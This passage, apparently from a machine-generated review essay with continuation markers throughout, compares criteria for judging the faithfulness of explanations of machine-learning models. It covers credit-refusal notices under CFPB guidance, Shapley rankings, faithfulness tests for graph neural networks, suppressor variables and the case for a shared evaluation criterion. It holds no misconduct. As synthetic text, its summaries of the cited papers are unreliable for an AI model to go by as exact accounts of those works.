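Ranking the factors by their individual effects would not be a good remedy. Credit history and utilisation would come first, with an effect of 4 each, but an applicant who corrected both would gain only 4, because the second correction adds nothing to the first. The bank's choice is better for someone who acts on the whole notice. The most useful notice would list missed payments and one interacting factor, but neither ranking produces it.

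Measuring the effect of each factor separately can also miss a reason entirely. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues therefore use the case to show what anyone using the Shapley ranking still has to justify, and they do not propose a rule to replace it.

### What the law and the purpose decide

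*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule on refusal notices, requires lenders to describe the factors actually scored and to include every principal reason for a refusal. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

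The interpretation lets lenders choose the reference more freely. It describes two acceptable methods for finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

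The two methods can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for payment history and 10 for utilisation. Compared with applicants just above the pass mark, who average 20 for payment history and 25 for utilisation, the applicant has a larger shortfall in utilisation. Compared with all applicants, who average 35 and 28, the larger shortfall is in payment history.

Shanklin and colleagues use the notice's purpose to narrow this choice. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and Congress also meant it to show people where they fell short. Both purposes favour a reference close to the cut-off. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, though they describe the common practice as choosing a reference with very favourable values and use a favourable profile in their own illustration. They note that using the closest point on the boundary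 would give every customer a different reference, which may be hard to explain.

Even when the reference is close to the cut-off, the explanation can depend on which applicants it includes. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and a utilisation of 53%. Delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores between this applicant and a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. When the same model compared the same applicant with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and an average utilisation of 27%, revolving credit (such as card debt) contributed most.

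How to treat interactions is even less settled. Both methods in the CFPB's interpretation compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, which works for a scorecard that adds up points. When factors interact, no factor has a score of its own to compare. The purpose of the notice doesn't resolve this either. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, which suits a notice that assigns responsibility, but a notice meant to help people find errors is more useful if it names a factor whose correction would remove the whole effect. If a model had only four factors, the lender could name them all and avoid the problem, but most credit models have many more.

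The case study therefore supports a qualified version of Shanklin and colleagues' position. The setting rules out some choices and favours others, but leaves open one that changes which reasons the applicant receives. They also examined only the comparisons in the bank's procedure and left assessment and aggregation for later work.

### Disagreement that comes from a bad test

A purpose cannot justify a criterion that doesn't measure what its users want it to measure. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found both legitimate disagreement and error in tests for graph neural networks (GNNs). The input to these networks is a graph, which is a set of points and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. An explanation is the part of the graph that mattered to the output.

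Azzolin and colleagues put seven metrics into one template with two settings: which changes to the graph the tester allows, and how the tester measures the change in the output. Some metrics check whether the explanation is sufficient by changing the rest of the graph, and others check whether it is necessary by changing the explanation itself. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, changing only the first setting can move the result across the measure's whole range. They conclude that nobody can interpret a faithfulness result without knowing the settings, and that a bank certifying its explanations should not be able to withhold those settings.

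They also compared the explanations from three networks on an artificial benchmark, with less dramatic results than the proof. When they replaced the part of each graph outside the explanation with part of another graph, a network called LECI scored 81 on sufficiency and one called GSAT scored 78. When they only deleted random links, GSAT led by 84 to 82. Each figure varied by one to three points between training runs, so the reversal is slight.

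The usual metrics make an outright error in measuring necessity. In a chain of points, for example, a network might label the first point using only its immediate neighbour. A perfect explanation contains only the link between those two points, while a bad one lists every link in the chain. The metrics delete everything in the explanation, which cuts off the first point in both cases, so both explanations get the same result. Deleting a random share of the links doesn't help, because the chance of deleting the important link is the same however many useless ones are listed with it.

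Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of links. If they delete one, the perfect explanation always loses the link that matters, while an explanation with ten links loses it only one time in ten. They tested this on GSAT by expanding its explanations from the top 30% of links to the top 90%. The new measure fell from 54 to 34, as it should when an explanation includes more irrelevant links, while an older measure rose from 18 to 21.

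This disagreement between the old and new measures is a fault to repair, because a necessity measure should penalize an explanation for including useless links. Comprehensiveness also fails to penalize useless parts of a rationale, so a fair comparison uses rationales of the same length.

They also prove that a perfectly faithful explanation is useless for one large class of networks. These networks are *injective*, meaning they never give two different graphs the same internal representation. Changing any part of the graph visible to the network therefore has some effect, so only the whole visible graph passes the strict test of sufficiency. A usable criterion must specify how large an effect must be to count, and the meaning of "faithful" does not determine that size either.

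### True of the model or true of the world?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, also want to start from the purpose of an explanation, but they ask for more than faithfulness. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is unrelated to age, while blood pressure also rises with age. A good model might subtract the normal pressure for the patient's age from the measured pressure. For a reading of 150 and a normal value of 130, its score is 20. If a tester substitutes a younger age with a normal value of 115, the score rises to 35.

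A perturbation test correctly shows that age matters to the model, but a doctor might wrongly conclude that age is linked to the disease. Statisticians call such a variable a *suppressor*. It carries no information about the outcome by itself, but it improves the prediction by cancelling irrelevant variation in another feature.

Haufe and colleagues therefore propose the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if it gives significant importance only to features statistically associated with the outcome the model was trained to predict. Many popular methods lack it, including the gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and usually Shapley values. Tests that remove features cannot detect the problem, because removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse.

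This requirement differs from faithfulness because the explanation is checked against the data, whereas under all eight of Shanklin and colleagues' criteria it is checked against the model. The two can conflict in a refusal notice. The CFPB requires lenders to disclose a principal reason such as "age of automobile" even if its relationship to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. If a suppressor in the lender's model was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender would have to name it, but an explanation with the statistical association property would leave it out.

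Sudjianto and Burakov separate the same two questions for lenders. Their measure, conditional weight of evidence, is how much the log-odds of default change when one factor is learned and the rest of the record is known. If learning a borrower's utilisation raises the estimated chance of default from 10% to 20%, the odds rise 2.25-fold and the evidence is log 2.25, or 0.81. They write that a reason for refusal must explain the difference in the model's scores, and that this evidence is not such a reason.

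Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what people need to know, then define a correct answer formally, and only then design a method. Researchers would next evaluate the method with proofs and tests on data with known answers, and would consider robustness last. Haufe and colleagues expect this process to produce several definitions of correctness. A regulator checking for discrimination, a doctor checking for irrelevant features and a developer looking for unused inputs need different information, and no single explanation can give it to all three. Haufe and colleagues also admit that no formal proof can show that a definition captures what people wanted. Someone has to check that by talking to those people, so researchers still need to justify their choice of definition after formalisation has made it explicit.

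### The case for a single criterion

If every use can have its own criterion, results become hard to compare. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explainability research already has this problem because it has produced methods faster than definitions. They had a language model classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method and 56% as reporting an evaluation of faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining any goal of explanation. At least 45% therefore evaluated faithfulness without such a definition. These figures are approximate, since human readers agreed with 88% of the 25 model answers that were checked.

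Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Advice to choose a criterion and justify it may not help people in that position much, while one standard test would at least give them somewhere to start.

Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, with theory following later. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of success in predictive accuracy, and that explainability has no comparable measure. This reply is also a good argument for a shared criterion, because even an imperfect measure lets researchers see whether they are making progress. But Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that no single test captures all of faithfulness. Instead of asking for a universal criterion,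 they want researchers to show that a metric predicts success at a particular task before relying on it.

A shared criterion would also make it harder to choose settings so that a favoured method wins, as Wickstrøm and colleagues did. Asking for a justification may not prevent this. In the credit case, a lender could pick whichever method produced the less embarrassing notice, because it could defend the Shapley ranking as a fair division of responsibility or the individual effects as more useful to applicants. A rule that applied to every lender would remove that option. It would also have little downside when a model is nearly additive, because most of the criteria then agree.

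These are good reasons to fix one criterion within a setting, but they do not show that every setting should use the same one. A regulator could require all lenders to use one reference and one treatment of interactions, and applicants would benefit from the consistency even if doctors needed something else. The regulator would still have to choose between the notices in the table above, each of which gives true information about the model. Until somebody does, publishing the settings, as Azzolin and colleagues ask, and the reasons for them, as Shanklin and colleagues ask, would at least let an outsider object.

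### What each framework covers

The faithfulness functional covers less than its name suggests, because it scores one fixed explanation of one fixed model. This excludes max-sensitivity, which compares the explanations of two inputs, and the parameter randomisation test, which compares the explanations of two models. Choosing different comparisons would not help, because the assessment can use only the model's scores, not a second explanation. Shanklin and colleagues also exclude ROAR, because retraining changes the model.

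The other frameworks also have gaps. In the table, "intended" means that GEF's developers designed it to integrate such tests, though a criterion based on how much things change may not do everything the original tests do.

| Framework | What it puts in a common form | Tests that alter the input and measure the score | Robustness tests | Tests that alter the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert and colleagues' account of removal | 26 explanation methods | No, it describes methods | No | No |
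| Han and colleagues' local approximation | Eight attribution methods | No, it describes methods | No | No |
| Faithfulness functional | Eight criteria for attributions and rationales | Yes | No | No |
| Azzolin and colleagues' template | Seven metrics for graph networks | Yes | No | No |
| DeepFaith | Ten metrics for attributions | Yes | No | No |
| GEF | Changes in an explanation and changes in the model | Intended | Intended | Intended |
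| Kumar's surrogate form | Measures for concept-based explanations | No, it checks whether the explanation reproduces the output | No | No |
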